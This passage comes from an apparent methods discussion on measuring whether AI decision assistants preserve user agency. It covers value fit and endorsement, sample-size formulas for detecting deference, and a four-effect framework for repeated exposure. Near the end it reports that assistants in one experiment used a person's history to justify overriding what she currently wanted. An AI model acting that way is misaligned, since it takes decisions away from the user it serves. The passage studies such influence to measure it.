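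According to the philosophical argument for delegation, the user's control lies in the goal she sets, her continuing endorsement and her power to end the arrangement. The outcome should therefore fit the values she recorded, and she should still endorse it once she knows how it came about. Suppose that unaided people pick the option that fits their recorded values 80% of the time. Users lose little control over the result if an agent also does so 80% of the time, but an agent that does so 55% of the time is barely better than a coin flip. Users may then have left too much out of their instructions, and the agent should have asked more questions.

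An agent that bought everyone a good mattress would have a high average fit, so researchers should also look separately at people with unusual values and check that different values lead to different purchases. They should check the agent's reasons too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes advisers that match a person's decisions from advisers that match her reasoning. An agent that picks a quiet flat for the nurse only because it is cheap will choose badly for her when a cheap flat above a bar becomes available.

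Fit and endorsement also make up for each other's weaknesses. If two options are on a par, as Chang thinks some are, recorded values may favour neither, and only later endorsement can provide evidence. Endorsement alone is weak evidence, because people grow fond of what they own and may come to judge it by the agent's standards. Poor fit with unusually many exchanges would be strong evidence against delegation. Poor fit with few exchanges is harder to interpret, since those users may have discovered something they like or merely got used to what they have.

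### How many decisions such a study needs

Suppose people follow the lean 86% of the time when the AI evaluates for them and 75% when it only informs them. In flip rates, that is a fall from 0.72 to 0.50. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.86 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.86 − 0.75)² ≈ 200

independent decisions. That is as many as the Greenfields analysts made in the whole trial. A fall to 80% instead of 75% would take about 610 per group.

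Four decisions by one person aren't fully independent, because some people defer more than others. With *m* decisions per person and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the number of decisions needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.2, each group needs 320 decisions from 80 people instead of 200 from 50. If *ρ* is 0.5, each group needs 500 decisions from 125 people.

Showing that agency is preserved takes more data than showing a difference. A study that finds no significant influence may have been too small to detect any. To claim preservation, researchers would have to name the largest flip rate they could accept and show that the true rate is below it. If the limit is 10 percentage points and the AI has no influence, they would need about 620 independent decisions for an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 5% test.

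### Repeated exposure

A study like this covers one afternoon's use, but people keep an assistant for months, and over that time they may come to trust it more, tire of it, or learn when it goes wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. The paper separates four effects. The example uses invented figures for how often people's decisions fit their recorded values in week 20.

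| People's history with the AI | Decisions that fit their values in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| First get it in week 20 | 78% |
| Have had it all along | 66% |
| Had it until week 20, then lost it | 62% |

- The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who never had the AI: 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users: 66 − 78 = −12 points.
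- The global effect compares long-term users with people who never had it: 66 − 70 = −4 points. It is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it: 62 − 70 = −8 points. A negative figure suggests that using it has made them worse at deciding alone.

A one-day trial of this assistant would show a gain of about eight points but miss the later loss. The gain may have disappeared because users became too trusting or because they started to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Measuring the flip rate again in week 20 would also help, because the rate should rise if users have become too trusting and fall if they are ignoring advice.

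Many trials, including the sepsis trial, randomise single decisions, so the same person has the AI for some decisions and not for others. This is efficient, but her unaided decisions may already reflect what she has learnt from the AI, and her aided decisions reflect only part-time use.

One of Wang and Baiocchi's models shows how much a trial can understate the effects of constant AI use. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and constant use eventually makes people agree with it 20 points more often. If a trial gives them the AI for only half of their decisions, the habit of agreeing grows half as strong, so the trial understates their eventual agreement by 10 points and the effect on accuracy by 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points. If a coin flip decided which option the AI favored, the AI would match any fixed preference only half the time, and the error in accuracy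 would be zero. A researcher who tracked only accuracy could then miss the growing deference.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some get it at staggered times, and others lose it at staggered times. This allows researchers to estimate all four effects without bias, but it takes many people. In simulations in which people grew more reliant on the AI, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more precisely than randomising single decisions if the habit was strong, and more than about 3,700 if it was weak.

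The method assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial and gives one definite recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that large language models break both assumptions, since they adapt to each user and produce long answers. The assistants in Yang's experiment, for example, used their history with a person to justify overriding what she currently wanted. If both the nurse and her assistant have changed by week 20, a rise in agreement could mean that she now defers to it or that it has learnt what she likes. Randomising the lean again in week 20 would help distinguish these, because if the assistant had only learnt her tastes, she would stop agreeing when it argued for a flat she disliked.
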